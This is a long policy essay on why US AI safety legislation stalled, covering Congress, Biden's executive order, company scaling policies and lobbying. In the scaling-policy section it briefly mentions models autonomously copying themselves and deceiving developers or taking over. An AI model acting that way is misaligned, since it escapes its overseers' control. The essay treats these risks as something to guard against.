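Senators first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022. Its central provision was a "duty of care", which would have made social media platforms take steps to reduce certain harms to children. By February 2024 it had enough votes to pass the Senate, according to Tech Policy Press, but the Senate didn't pass it until 30 July, by 91 votes to 3. House leaders then refused to schedule a vote. A Republican aide quoted in Axios' *House leadership punts kids online safety to next year* (2024) thought the House would have passed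 the bill that day if its leaders had allowed a vote. The Record reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson worried the duty of care might lead to violations of free speech.

The bill expired when that Congress ended. In June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 for a package containing a version without the duty of care, but key senators gave it little chance in that form (Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026)). The Senate's version had made no progress since it was reintroduced a year earlier (Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*).

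The privacy bill failed earlier in the process. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had helped stop an earlier privacy bill, but in 2024 she backed a new one with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the corresponding House committee. Leading House Republicans pressed McMorris Rodgers to delay it, The Washington Times (2024) reported. On 27 June, a staff member cancelled the House committee's session on the bill five minutes before it was due to start (IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain*). Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024) attributes the cancellation to Republican opposition to letting individuals sue companies.

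These are only two bills, and AI safety had an advantage over both because the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly asking for regulation. Still, a bill with 91 votes in the Senate failed because a few people in the House didn't want it. A frontier AI bill would have had much less support and faced the same people.

Congress can pass a binding technology law quickly. In March 2024 members introduced a bill to force the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, and Biden signed it seven weeks later as part of a foreign aid package. But fear of China was the main reason to support the TikTok bill, and opponents of AI regulation used that same fear as a reason to leave American companies alone.

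### Schumer's forums

As majority leader, Schumer could have given an AI bill floor time, and few senators were more interested in the subject. In June 2023 he announced a series of "AI Insight Forums", which he hosted that autumn with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. He wanted the guests to look for consensus "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed-door*. The first forum was closed to the press and the public.

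Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Jack Clark of Anthropic attended that Senate forum on 13 September, according to a list kept by the trade association CDIA. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also attended. The guest list included the civil-rights leader Maya Wiley, but some senators and attendees disliked that the event was private and that so many technology executives were there (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*).

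Safety advocates attended later meetings, and the movement's more alarming views reached the Senate in 2023. The 21 guests at the second forum included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, and the investor Marc Andreessen, one of the fiercest opponents of AI regulation (VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging*). Other sessions covered jobs, elections and copyright, and one covered "doomsday scenarios" (Fortune, 2023). Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at that session alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

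Nobody was writing a bill at Senator Schumer's AI forums in 2023. Before the first meeting, Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) noted that any substantive work would happen in the committees. When the ninth and last forum ended on 6 December, Schumer said that work on drafting bipartisan legislation was continuing.

In May 2024, after hearing from more than 150 experts, the four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (SiliconANGLE, *Bipartisan Senate group proposes $32B in annual federal funding for AI innovation* (2024)). They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. They also asked committees to work out which circumstances would justify compulsory testing of the most powerful models before release, a question Altman and several senators had discussed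 a year earlier. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the document. The law firm Mintz still thought a comprehensive AI law unlikely in that Congress (*Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024)).

The forums probably delayed advocates somewhat, since senators could take part without committing to anything. They are weak evidence that Schumer would have refused a specific bill, because no one seems to have brought him a frontier-model bill that nine Republicans supported.

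### What staff and voters thought

Akash Wasil, the critic of voluntary commitments, went to Washington in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety and had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. He described the meetings that December in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with another forum user, hath.

Wasil had expected congressional staff to find extinction from AI far-fetched. Most had no firm opinion, and many were eager to meet anyone who could explain what a large language model was. Some were already worried. But they had around 100 priorities, and a common reaction was relief that somebody else was working on the problem. About 10% of the offices he spoke to were considering introducing AI legislation or playing a major part in someone else's, according to *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and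 hath. Wasil counted roughly four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction and could have helped to move a bill.

Many asked whether he had draft legislation for the licensing system he was describing. He didn't, and later wished he had. But he left with a lower opinion of Congress's ability to pass anything, because a bill could fail at so many steps, especially when it needed votes from both parties.

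One reader with experience in Washington thought even this account was too hopeful. The reader pointed out that Wasil's original account never mentioned committees or their chairs. The reader also argued that the least powerful members are the easiest to meet, because their staff are there to make visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important. He had mostly met junior and mid-level staff, so his meetings are better evidence that staff were curious than that members would have voted for a law.

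Polls showed a similar gap between how many people supported regulating AI and how many considered it a priority. In a spring 2023 survey, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of American adults favoured regulating AI in roughly the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. About half supported a pause on some AI research, twice as many as opposed it. But about 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and hardly anyone named it when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. A senator who ignored AI went against most voters' views but was unlikely to lose votes over it.

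### Three targets with different odds

"Binding law" could have meant several things in 2023, some much easier to pass than others. The percentages here are rough judgements about the whole 118th Congress, assuming a serious campaign that started by the summer of 2023.

A licensing law had perhaps a 1–2% chance of passing. It needed a new agency or a large expansion of an old one, a budget, and votes from nine Republican senators, and the House was an even bigger obstacle than the Senate. A few Republican senators, such as Graham and Hawley, had shown real interest, but Hawley and Blumenthal never turned their framework into a bill in that Congress.

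**Mandatory testing and reporting** might have had a 5–10% chance of becoming law. An existing department could have collected the results, and seven companies had already promised in July to test their models. A short reporting requirement would have had by far its best chance in the annual defence bill, which made up 973 of the 1,114 pages of law that Congress enacted in 2023. But the AI provisions its negotiators adopted mostly concerned the Pentagon's own use of AI, not civilian companies.

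**Smaller measures**, such as protection for whistleblowers at AI companies or a permanent legal basis for a safety institute, had perhaps a 15–25% chance of passing. They cost little and restricted nobody's products. Congress came closest to passing a law on the institute. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved Cantwell and Young's bill to give it a legal basis, and a House committee approved its own version. That October dozens of companies and non-profits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged congressional leaders to pass legislation by the end of the year, but neither bill became law. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a whistleblower bill in 2025, so the idea could attract Republicans, though perhaps not as early as 2023.

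The charge's second premise, that the movement could have won more than voluntary measures, is therefore weak for licensing and only moderately plausible for the smallest binding measures. Those measures also wouldn't have let anyone stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Biden's executive order

With Congress unlikely to act, many advocates and officials turned to the president. Executive Order 14110 gave federal agencies well over a hundred instructions, but its most important provisions for frontier models were reporting duties.

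Biden based these on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the government demand information from companies about industries important to national defence. The Commerce Department was to require three kinds of information from anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training from spies and hackers
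- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. No publicly known model had reached the general threshold when Biden signed the order.

Companies also had to report the location and size of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At that theoretical speed, training a model at the general threshold of 10^26 operations would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run well below their maximum speed, so it would take perhaps a month. The government would therefore know where someone could train a covered model before anyone tried.

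Under the act, a person who wilfully refuses such a request can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, which makes the order partly binding law. But the fine is trivial to a company that spends many millions on training, and the order gave nobody the power to stop a company from releasing a model after reporting an alarming test result.

Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the Commerce Department soon set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute there to help. Under a different law, on international economic emergencies, he called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Long sections covered civil rights, workers, immigration and the government's own use of AI.

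Under Biden's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department began asking companies for information in January 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September, but it never finished the rule. Republicans had by then promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, without needing a vote in Congress, and three days later told agencies to review what they had done under it.

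Green-Lowe thought it was careless to push for an executive order backed by only one party, and had advised advocates to insist on sponsors from both. He believed that going around legislators made it harder to win their support later, and that the order would be of little use without later laws. He didn't think the small reduction in risk justified this.

One commenter on his posts defended the order, despite worrying more than he did about lasting Republican hostility. The commenter argued that it had raised the profile of safety evaluations inside the companies and made it normal to discuss rules for training as well as release. Requiring companies to report bad results also gives them a reason to get better ones. Many advocates had favoured executive action because they expected nothing significant from Congress and thought time was short.

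Green-Lowe is right that the order was fragile, but it's much less clear that it turned Republicans against AI safety. Cruz and others had their own reasons to oppose regulation, and a Democratic bill with the same contents would have provoked many of the same complaints. The order's breadth may have done as much harm as its lack of Republican support. Because the order combined the reporting duty with rules on civil rights and workers, Republicans could promise to repeal all of it without explaining why developers shouldn't report a dangerous test result.

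### Was a long shot worth trying?

Even Green-Lowe, whose group lobbied for one of the most ambitious bills, wasn't especially optimistic that Congress would pass it soon. The group mainly wanted to have bill text and some allies ready for a crisis, which was a sensible reason to campaign even if the bill would probably fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a federal testing law is worth 100 points, a serious campaign has a 3% chance of winning it, and the same people and money would do 1 point of good elsewhere. The campaign's expected net value is 0.03 × 100 − 1 = 2 points, so advocates should run it even though it has a 97% chance of failing.

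Now suppose that a failed campaign has a 10% chance of provoking an organised opposition, which cuts the chance of a similar law later by 30 percentage points, a loss worth 30 points. The expected damage is 0.97 × 0.10 × 30, or about 2.9 points, so the campaign is now worth about −0.9 points and advocates should not run it. The break-even chance of a backlash is about 7%, so two people who agree that Congress would almost certainly reject the law could still disagree about whether to campaign for it.

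A failed campaign can also have benefits. Suppose one that provokes no backlash leaves behind a draft and some friendly staffers, and these raise the chance of a later law by 2 points. That adds about 1.7 points to the campaign's expected value, which makes it worthwhile again, with a net gain of about 0.8 points.

Low odds therefore don't excuse the movement for not trying, unless trying was expensive or likely to backfire, but they do limit how much it can have squandered. If trying had a 3% chance of producing a binding law, advocates who didn't try gave up only that 3% chance, and the outcome in Congress would probably have been the same either way.

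Asking Congress to act in 2023 took little effort, and a small request carried little risk. Wasil got his meetings by sending a mass email, though he had no lobbying experience. Most of the 10 to 20 people he consulted beforehand found the idea important and neglected but confusing. Several encouraged him, while one prominent figure in AI governance didn't want him to go ahead. He also noted fears in Washington that inept newcomers would weaken existing efforts. Leicht's evidence from California suggests that backlash was a real danger, at least for a large and visible bill. Backlash was much less likely for a whistleblower clause or a reporting duty in the defence bill, because negotiators drop many such proposals every year and few opponents would form a coalition over a failed two-page amendment.

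## Whether backing company scaling policies held back regulation

In the months after Wasil's trip to Congress, some of the movement's best-connected people were trying to influence AI companies instead. They helped write scaling policies, defended them in public and urged more developers to adopt them. Critics suspect that these people preferred voluntary commitments to laws, which is mostly false. They also suspect that the commitments made laws less likely, but that is much harder to determine.

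### How a scaling policy works

METR, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, set out the general design in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. According to METR, a good policy commits the company in advance to stop if tests show a dangerous capability and the safeguards aren't ready, and gives outsiders some way to check.

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed its own model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially raising the risk that someone would deliberately cause a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths. It could also get there by showing early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. The self-copying threshold is the easier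 one to follow because it has a number:

1. A model crosses the threshold if it succeeds at 50% of a set of tasks that test autonomous replication.
2. Anthropic tests for this each time the model's "effective compute" grows fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is roughly the computation the training would have taken without any improvement in methods.
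3. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic must secure the weights so well that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be able to steal them, and a foreign state could do so only at significant expense. Before using or releasing the model, it must also have experts try, and fail, to get seriously dangerous help from it.
4. If a test gives a warning and the security isn't ready, Anthropic pauses training. It can resume once it has the security in place, or if it finds that the test was too cautious. If the model is already past the danger point, Anthropic locks down the weights and considers deleting them.

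Anthropic aimed for its tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would really worry. If a model fell just short of triggering the warning, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be only about two-thirds of that worrying level.

The policy had gaps, some of them deliberate. Anthropic hadn't yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. Its board could change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, Anthropic could loosen the rules after consulting governments.

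In an online argument that autumn, one critic complained that Anthropic could complete the checklist of ASL-3 security measures whenever it liked, so it would never really have to stop. A defender replied that Anthropic still had to finish the list before it had an ASL-3 model, and would have to stop if it was late. Both read the policy correctly, but most people mean much more by a pause than a delay while a company finishes its security work.

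### The dispute of autumn 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the policy, made the most enthusiastic case for it that October in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He thought campaigns for a pause were useful but vague, because campaigners rarely explained what would end the pause, whereas a scaling policy included that condition. He also thought companies would accept a scaling policy more readily, since its strictest rules would apply only to future models and would place little burden on the companies in the meantime.

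Hubinger described how this could lead to law. Companies would publish policies, and governments would see them working and turn them into "hard regulation". Meanwhile, researchers would learn to examine a model's inner workings well enough to rule out that it was deceiving them. By the time models might be capable of taking over, the law would require that examination, and a company that couldn't pass it would have to stop. He argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry when 80% of its companies have accepted a safety standard and the rest are charging ahead. He also thought early wins would bring advocates more influence later, as winning votes in Congress tends to do for American presidents.

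Paul Christiano, who had developed much of the idea, was more guarded in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He didn't consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation, because some companies wouldn't adopt them and nobody would properly oversee the ones that did. He thought a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. He expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" if he expected the opposite. He admitted he was no expert on this and had relied partly on the impressions of people who knew more about policy. He also said he had mostly recommended voluntary policies where the likely alternative was less action.

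In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, on more capable models and the chips used to train them, which might have to last for decades. But few people shared them, and he feared that a campaign for a pause would produce only a patchy one. He saw scaling policies as a compromise that might attract wide support, because people who thought the danger remote could still agree to stop if a test showed otherwise. He called regulation necessary and said it should almost certainly be stricter than companies' own rules.

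All three defenders therefore wanted binding law, although they weren't neutral. Hubinger worked for Anthropic, Christiano was promoting his own idea, and Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

Supporters of the policies were less careful about the impression they gave. METR now states on its page that it doesn't intend the policies "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". It edited that paragraph on 26 October, a month after publication, because readers worried that people would think the opposite. A reader of Hubinger's post later made a similar complaint about his title, which seemed to imply that a voluntary policy was as good as a pause. Hubinger replied, correctly, that government regulation was part of his plan, but an official who read only the title could easily have missed that.

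On 25 October, Siméon Campos, who was working on AI standards in Europe, published the most detailed attack on the scaling policies, *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He argued that other dangerous industries begin by deciding how much risk is acceptable. American nuclear regulators, for example, want a reactor design to suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. The scaling policies set limits on capabilities but never gave the probability of disaster that would remain. Anthropic called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could escape and survive. Campos pointed out that this might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

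Campos particularly disliked the exception for irresponsible competitors, which Wasil had also pointed out, and called it the "white knight clause". In METR's version, a company that used it would have to admit publicly that its scaling was no longer safe. He thought the clause destroyed the commitment, because every company believes it is one of the responsible ones. He conceded that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version.

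Campos also expected companies to promote the weak form of the policies to governments as the realistic option for legislation. He thought officials would probably accept it, because it seemed to offer safety without sacrifice and because nobody had put numbers on the details that separated a weak policy from a strong one. He wanted to rename the policies "voluntary safety commitments" and to have each one begin with a warning to governments not to adopt it.

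In a reply posted under the article, Hubinger accepted that the current policies weren't good enough, but he cared more about whether a weak rule now would make a stronger one easier to get later. He thought it would, because AI's growing economic importance would keep opening new policy windows "in rapid succession". Campos thought dangerous models would arrive before governments had time to revise their first attempt, so the two might have agreed about the policies if they had agreed about how much time was left.

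Other critics objected to using the policies even as a starting point for law. One argued that they let a company continue until a test showed danger, when the company should have had to prove that continuing was safe. A defender answered that running the tests was a way of proving it. A reader of Christiano's post called the whole approach regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The reader said Anthropic had invented its own form of risk management, ignored established ones, and now stood to have its invention made into law.

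Hubinger was right that there would be more policy windows, since Congress is considering frontier AI bills again. His 80% figure now looks less realistic. By the start of 2025, a reader returning to his post found the plan less promising because they saw no likely way to get decent policies from 80% of companies soon. The reader also doubted that the political climate would let American regulators enforce such policies even if companies had them.

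### What supporters thought they were buying

*Have we already lost?*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, emphasizes buying time more than passing laws in its account of the movement's plan as the author understood it in mid-2024. The first step was to gain that time, mainly through voluntary promises to stop under certain conditions. Developers would then use it to build AI systems strong enough to help with safety research but weak enough to control. The last step was to turn this help into technical and political solutions, and the author recalls that people put the least effort into planning this step.

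Supporters of the plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that there might be enough political will for a conditional promise to stop once it became truly dangerous. They therefore encouraged talented people to work on the evaluations that such promises depended on. They also invested heavily in Anthropic, partly as a place to try out the promises. According to the author, the community largely carried out the plan, but many of its governance and policy ideas failed.

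One reader replied that this was "the Constellation Plan", not the plan of the whole field. Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley where many safety researchers work. The reader added that Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, had put much of its effort into making sure other plans could go ahead too. This fits the record of 2023, when PauseAI was demonstrating and the Center for AI Policy was drafting a licensing bill. But the Constellation plan's backers had much better access to the companies, and to Open Philanthropy's money, than either group did.

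The retrospective makes the supporters' choice easier to understand. If they thought a law was out of reach and only needed a year or two of extra caution from a few companies, a promise might have been enough, but only if it held when a company most wanted to break it.

### How well the companies kept their promises

The White House commitments of July 2023 were broader and much vaguer than a scaling policy. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. At first these promises covered only models more powerful than any already released. Eight more companies signed in September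 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the companies had kept their promises. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored each of the 16 companies on what it had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

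| Company or commitment | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Apple | 13% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images, all companies | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws, all companies | 34% |
| Protecting model weights, all companies | 17% |

The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the lower figure fits the company scores it reports. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment.

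The 53% is not the share of promises that companies kept, because some scores are too low and others too high. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't discuss it scores zero for weight security, even though the companies hadn't promised to publish most of this information. Companies that didn't generate audio or images got full credit for marking them as AI-generated. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell which practices the commitments had caused. Every company described its models' abilities, for example, but companies also do that to sell their models.

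Still, nobody outside the companies could tell whether they had kept their commitments, because the White House had set up no way to check. The researchers counted only OpenAI and Anthropic as having arranged to share non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Biden's executive order partly addressed this problem by requiring reports on the largest models, but only until Trump revoked the order.

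In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, made more specific promises at the summit in Seoul. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* (2024), they agreed to assess the risks of their models, decide in advance which risks were intolerable, and keep below those limits. If they couldn't, they might halt development or release. In effect, they had agreed to adopt scaling policies, which they promised to publish by the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so around then, while xAI published a draft.

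Hubinger had wanted as many companies as possible to adopt scaling policies, so the Seoul summit was a success for his side, although publishing a policy is easier than following it.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had made the most specific promise, and for more than two years it seemed mostly successful. In May 2025 the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards. But on 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause when it lacked the required safeguards.

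Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to advance the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Some promises apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says aren't hard commitments. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances.

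Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic admitted that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

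The tests were also less decisive than Anthropic had expected. By 2026 its models had enough knowledge of biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. The company had hoped to persuade governments and competitors with evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, but it often wasn't sure whether one had.

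Finally, one company might be unable to provide some safeguards for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers wasn't currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped governments would be involved by then, but they had moved slowly.

Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change, argued over whether anyone had ever promised to pause alone. One pointed to an earlier essay that described the policies as a route to government action, with escape clauses. Another thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as having an unstated exception for when competitors didn't delay. Anthropic's 2023 policy settles most of this for Anthropic. The company committed to pausing whenever it couldn't meet its own safety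 requirements. The only exception for competitors was an extreme emergency in which it had consulted governments, which clearly didn't cover ordinary commercial competition.

The rewrite confirms what Wasil and Campos said about competition in 2023. It also shows a circular problem in the defenders' plan, because the promise was supposed to help bring about regulation, and Anthropic withdrew it partly because the regulation hadn't come.

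### What it costs to break a promise

Part of the movement had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier. After the Seoul summit, the Center for AI Safety wrote that scaling policies were useful as one layer of defence but didn't deserve most of the movement's political energy. It argued that companies could break them without serious consequences and that further campaigning for them was bringing diminishing returns. It wanted legal requirements, and suggested starting with the companies that design, make and rent out AI chips.

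A reader who had studied voluntary commitments in other industries objected to the claim about consequences. A company that abandons a public promise looks untrustworthy to customers, regulators and its own staff. Someone may sue it for deception if it used the promise to advertise a product, and its shareholders may sue if it's listed on a stock exchange. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle established teams and procedures. The reader added that when advocates dismiss a promise as soon as a company makes it, companies have less reason to make another.

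The reader was right that dropping a promise has consequences, and Anthropic's behaviour supports some of the argument. It kept its ASL-3 protections, explained the change at length and added new reporting duties, none of which it would have needed to do if the promise had meant nothing. But those consequences were too weak to protect the pledge to pause, which mattered most. The legal risks are also easy to avoid. A company deceives people if it claims to follow a rule while secretly breaking it, but Anthropic publicly changed its rule before the harder requirements took effect, which a company can't do with a statute.

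### Did the promises displace law?

Company scaling policies could have held back regulation by giving officials a reason not to legislate, leading them to copy a weak rule when they might have written a strong one, or using up effort that advocates could have spent on a bill.

In 2023 the White House treated the commitments as temporary. According to Wang and colleagues, the companies agreed to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Biden signed his executive order three months after the first seven companies made their promises, so he evidently didn't think the commitments were enough.

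Britain is a less clear case. Its government had recommended scaling policies to the companies, and Anthropic welcomed this in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak said he wouldn't rush to regulate. But he said this was because Britain believed in innovation and nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write sensible laws. He also said that companies shouldn't mark their own homework.

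France, Germany and Italy came closer to what the critics feared when they tried to replace binding rules in the EU's AI Act with codes of conduct, but they failed. In the United States, OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. OpenAI was directly trying to trade voluntary cooperation for less regulation, but it was offering a new arrangement rather than relying on its scaling policy.

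The promises may also have made Congress feel less need to act. Congressional staff had often told Wasil they were relieved that somebody else was working on the problem. They said this before the White House commitments, so the commitments didn't cause the relief, but news that seven companies had agreed to test their models probably added to it. The effect was probably small, because senators such as Cruz objected to regulation because of China and would have done so even if no company had promised anything.

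The worry about weak rules has more support. Karnofsky had conceded that governments might write the companies' policies into law and do nothing more ambitious. That is roughly what has happened where laws exist. Anthropic notes with approval that California, New York and the EU now expect developers to publish frameworks like its own, and believes policies such as its RSP helped inform these rules. Campos could reasonably say his prediction came true. But California adopted its version only after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, so the weaker rule there looks more like a fallback than the reason the stronger one failed.

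The best evidence that scaling policies displaced work on regulation is how the movement used its time and people. Karnofsky wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months trying to get scaling policies adopted. Supporters of the plan described in *Have we already lost?* steered talented people towards evaluations. Not all of them would have made good lobbyists, and even a serious campaign would probably have failed in that Congress. But the defenders' own plan needed governments to act, and none of their three posts named a bill, a legislator or anyone who would be responsible for asking governments to act. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that government engagement was a long-term project and wasn't "happening organically" as AI became more capable.

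## Lobbying and election spending

Companies that want something from Congress pay lobbyists, and many of their executives give money to candidates who are likely to support them. In 2023 the safety movement did little lobbying and almost no election spending. It relied mostly on experts, including some who worked inside Congress.

### Washington in 2023

The Future of Life Institute was already doing some lobbying in 2023, but the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy didn't register their first lobbyists until late that year, months after senators had talked about a licensing agency for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which now lobbies for AI safeguards, launched in 2024.

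The movement was better at placing people in government. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a little-known non-profit. Bordelon wrote that critics feared the network would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner. Fortune (2023) called the influence covert. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder had an interest.

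Politico's account of a takeover and the complaint that the movement had no political power are hard to reconcile, but both are partly true. A fellow who works for a senator can explain how a model works and improve the wording of a bill, but can't offer the senator votes, donations or the support of an organised group.

Experts had more success with the White House. The Washington Examiner reported that Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told a meeting there in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected the following week. Biden could sign an order once his own officials were convinced, while a bill needed votes from legislators who had never met a RAND researcher.

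Industry had far more lobbyists. OpenSecrets, which compiles federal disclosures, counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. They spent over $957 million on federal lobbying, but that total covers every issue they lobbied on, including taxes and privacy, because the disclosure forms don't separate spending by issue. Meta alone spent about $19.3 million. The specialised AI companies still spent little, about $260,000 for OpenAI and $280,000 for Anthropic. Green-Lowe thinks companies' total spending on influence is at least three to ten times what they disclose, since they also pay for think tanks, support staff and media campaigns.

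Leicht's theory is that the push for early regulation created the industry's opposition. These figures show that companies had plenty of lobbyists before the fight over SB 1047, but not which side the lobbyists took. A hospital asking for AI research money counts the same as a company fighting a licence. Clearer evidence of opposition came in December 2023, about two months before SB 1047 was introduced, when Ben Horowitz announced that his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would support candidates who favoured new technology and oppose those who wanted to choke it off. But his announcement came after the pause letter and Biden's order, so Leicht could still call it a reaction to the movement.

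### What a briefing can't do

Expert briefings help legislators understand a problem, while lobbyists ask them for a particular vote, follow the bill through its committees, suggest changes to the text and come back when something goes wrong.

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress on a small scale. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years and tried to see most of the people responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. Staffers often asked what other groups thought of a proposal, because few offices want to spend time on a bill that nobody else will support. A lobbyist who has already talked to those groups can answer. Three offices also accepted the organisation's edits to their draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed.

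Election money gives legislators a more personal reason to listen. Much of it now goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on advertising for or against candidates, as long as they don't donate to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. A super PAC can help elect a supporter to Congress. It can also discourage a sitting member from sponsoring a bill, perhaps without spending anything in that member's district, if the member has seen what happened to another candidate it opposed.

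### Klein's advice in July 2023

The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein said on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which many people in the movement listen to, that he expected Congress to regulate AI after something went visibly wrong, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or a huge scam. He thought legislators would then use whatever ideas were already available. His host suggested keeping some ambitious proposals in a drawer, but Klein wanted them "on a shelf where other people can reach them".

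He thought a proposal also had to come from a source that legislators already knew and trusted. He wanted advocates to get to know the people who would make the decisions, and to publish detailed plans that critics could attack. He defended think-tank papers that seem to have no readers, because a report read by only seven people can shape a law if five of them are congressional staffers working on the issue.

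Klein then asked the host, Rob Wiblin, which proposals in Congress interested him most. Wiblin mentioned transparency and interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers. Klein immediately asked whose package he meant. Klein had found that people who feared extinction from AI often couldn't name the legislators who mattered, according to a summary of 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023).

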